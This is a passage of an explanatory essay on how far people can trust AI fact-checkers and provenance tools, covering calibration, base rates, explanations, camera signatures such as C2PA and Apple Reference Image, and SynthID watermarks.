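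What people learn about an AI also goes out of date when the company changes its model. According to Lee and See, trust takes time to fall after a fault and to recover, and in one study it never fully recovered when the automation became more reliable. Someone who caught Grok making mistakes in 2025 may still distrust a much better model today.

### Stated confidence

A checker could show users how far to trust each verdict by attaching an estimated probability that it is correct. These probabilities are calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the verdicts marked 80% are correct. Researchers can test this by grouping many verdicts by probability and calculating the share that are correct in each group.

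The evidence so far on using AI to judge pictures is discouraging. The models' stated confidence was mostly uninformative, even in the test where the best models beat young adults at spotting AI-generated portraits.

Calibration alone wouldn't make a checker useful, because the checker would also have to give high probabilities to some verdicts and low ones to others, and be right about which was which. A checker that was right about 55% of clips could attach a probability of 55% to every verdict and be perfectly calibrated, but users would learn almost nothing from it.

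The chance that a clip is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the user's clips. Suppose a company calibrates its checker on a collection in which half the clips are fake, and the checker gives a clip a 90% chance of being fake, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. For a user whose clips are only 5% fake, the chance should be about 32%. A well-designed checker would therefore report either the share of fakes it assumes or the likelihood ratio, so that users could calculate the chance for their own clips.

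Users can also misread an AI's honest expression of doubt. In the 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in two false headlines rose when ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about them. "I found no evidence either way" might be safer wording than "this is possible".

### Reasons and links

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of the experiments, finds that explanations have rarely helped people see when an AI was wrong, though many researchers had hoped they would. It also finds that in many studies explanations made people's reliance on the AI less appropriate.

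People may follow more of an AI's correct advice without getting better at telling it from wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode only 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The experiment found no clear difference between the effect of explanations on following correct advice and on following wrong advice. The explanations may just have made people more willing to follow the AI, which improves results whenever the AI is usually right.

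Links could do more, because they let a user look at the evidence. But the people who most need to follow them may be the least likely to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions trusted the AI less, while those who used its explanations trusted it more, though both relationships were fairly weak. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If distrust is what makes people check, those who trust a chatbot too much will rarely discover its mistakes, like the highly trusting operators that Lee and See describe.

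Fewer than half of the people who get news from chatbots say they often click through to the original story, and Liao and Sundar's verification buttons lowered trust only among people who clicked them.

### Published error rates and second checks

Users can't learn a checker's error rates from experience, so somebody else has to measure them. The user in the base-rate example needs to know how many fakes the checker misses and how many genuine clips it rejects, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. She also needs separate figures for different kinds of question, such as whether AI made a clip and where it was filmed, and for new and settled events. These figures would give her trust the specificity that Lee and See call for.

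Such tests need only about 250 genuine clips to measure a pass rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points. Keeping the results current as models and fakes change is harder. It is also unclear whether people would read the figures, or remember them when they saw a shocking clip.

A user can also get a second opinion, which is most useful when it is reached independently of the first. But asking several checkers is risky if she stops as soon as one gives the answer she wants. Suppose five checkers each wrongly reject 20% of genuine clips, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them calls a given genuine clip fake is 67%. If the clip showed a minister's wrongdoing, the minister's supporters could try all five checkers and post only a verdict of "fake". If the other four had called the clip genuine, the five verdicts together would be strong evidence that it was real.

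### Signed photographs

Another independent way to check a file is to look for a record of where it came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, produces the main standard for these records, which are called Content Credentials. A credential can list the camera that took a picture, the software that changed it and any AI tools involved, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026).

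The record depends on a digital signature. A camera or program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the file without adding a new signed entry, its contents no longer match the signed code and the check fails.

Apple (2026) argues that systems based on C2PA leave a gap because they add the record after the camera has captured the picture. If an attacker compromises any step in the editing chain, viewers can't tell. Apple was promoting its own alternative, Apple Reference Image, which it introduced in September 2026 on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

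In Apple's system, the photographer switches to a special mode, in which the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's software can alter them. The phone already holds a recent timestamp from Apple and requests another after the picture, so the photograph must have been taken between the two. If the photographer wants to publish the picture, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers. These check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable image and add a signature that all such images share. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone, which protects people who photograph dangerous events.

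Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, considers the feature the most reliable way yet to ensure that a photograph shows reality. Gregory has spent years building such tools and helped develop principles for C2PA. Apple can revoke all the images from a sensor if its pictures start to look physically implausible.

Even a perfect signature proves only what reached the camera's sensor. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the possibility of photographing a screen, which could give a fake picture a genuine signature. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a system that can check whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or an image on a screen.

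A signature can't show whether a scene was staged or whether a caption is true. Apple's timestamps would expose an old photograph presented as today's news. But the system doesn't rely on location, so it couldn't show whether a fire was in Glasgow or Tel Aviv.

Genuine pictures can easily lose their credentials. A screenshot is a new file without the original's credentials, and some apps discard them when saving or compressing a picture. People can also remove them deliberately with basic editing tools (gen-ai.news, *Google's SynthID AI Detector is Now Freely Available to Everyone*, 2026).

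### Watermarks in AI-generated media

A watermark marks synthetic media rather than genuine recordings. Google's SynthID changes the pixels of an image, the frames of a video or the waveform of a sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern of changes. Google made the pattern part of the content so that it would survive cropping, compression and even screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*).

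If the detector finds a watermark, the file very probably passed through an AI tool that adds one. The event may still be real, since someone might have used AI to sharpen a photograph of it. Someone could even run a genuine picture through such a tool to discredit it, then circulate the marked copy. In that case, finding the unmarked original would matter more than the detector's result.

If Google's SynthID detector finds nothing, the file may be genuine, may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or may have lost its watermark through heavy editing. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector covered content from four companies when it opened to the public on 7 October 2026. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that it will "soon" work with Apple's models too. OpenAI's separate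 checker for images and audio looks for both C2PA records and SynthID but detects only content made with OpenAI's tools.

### What a missing mark proves

How much a viewer can learn from a missing mark depends on how many files would normally have one. Suppose she thinks a picture has a 50% chance of being genuine. Suppose also that fakes never carry a valid camera signature and genuine pictures never carry an AI watermark. The table shows the chance that the picture is genuine if she looks for a mark and finds none.

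| How common the mark is | No camera signature (if this share of genuine pictures has one) | No AI watermark (if this share of fakes has one) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 51% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

Camera signatures are probably still near the top row. Apple's system works only with the main camera of two new phone models, and photographers have to turn it on. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its system to individual photographers. In December 2026, though, Sony still supported only still images. A guest who filmed a minister at a private dinner would almost certainly have no signature. The C2PA standards themselves are used more widely. Gregory lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies using them, but that doesn't show how many of the pictures people see still have their records.

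Watermarks are much more common. Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content carry SynthID, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). But the viewer needs to know what share of fakes are marked, and that depends on who made them. Someone who generates a joke video with a popular app will probably leave the watermark in, while a propagandist can choose a generator that doesn't add one. A missing watermark is therefore weakest as evidence that a clip is real when people have the most reason to fake it.

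If camera signatures become common, a picture without one will look much more suspicious. This would make it harder to pass off fakes, but also easier to dismiss a genuine picture from a witness whose phone is too old to sign it.
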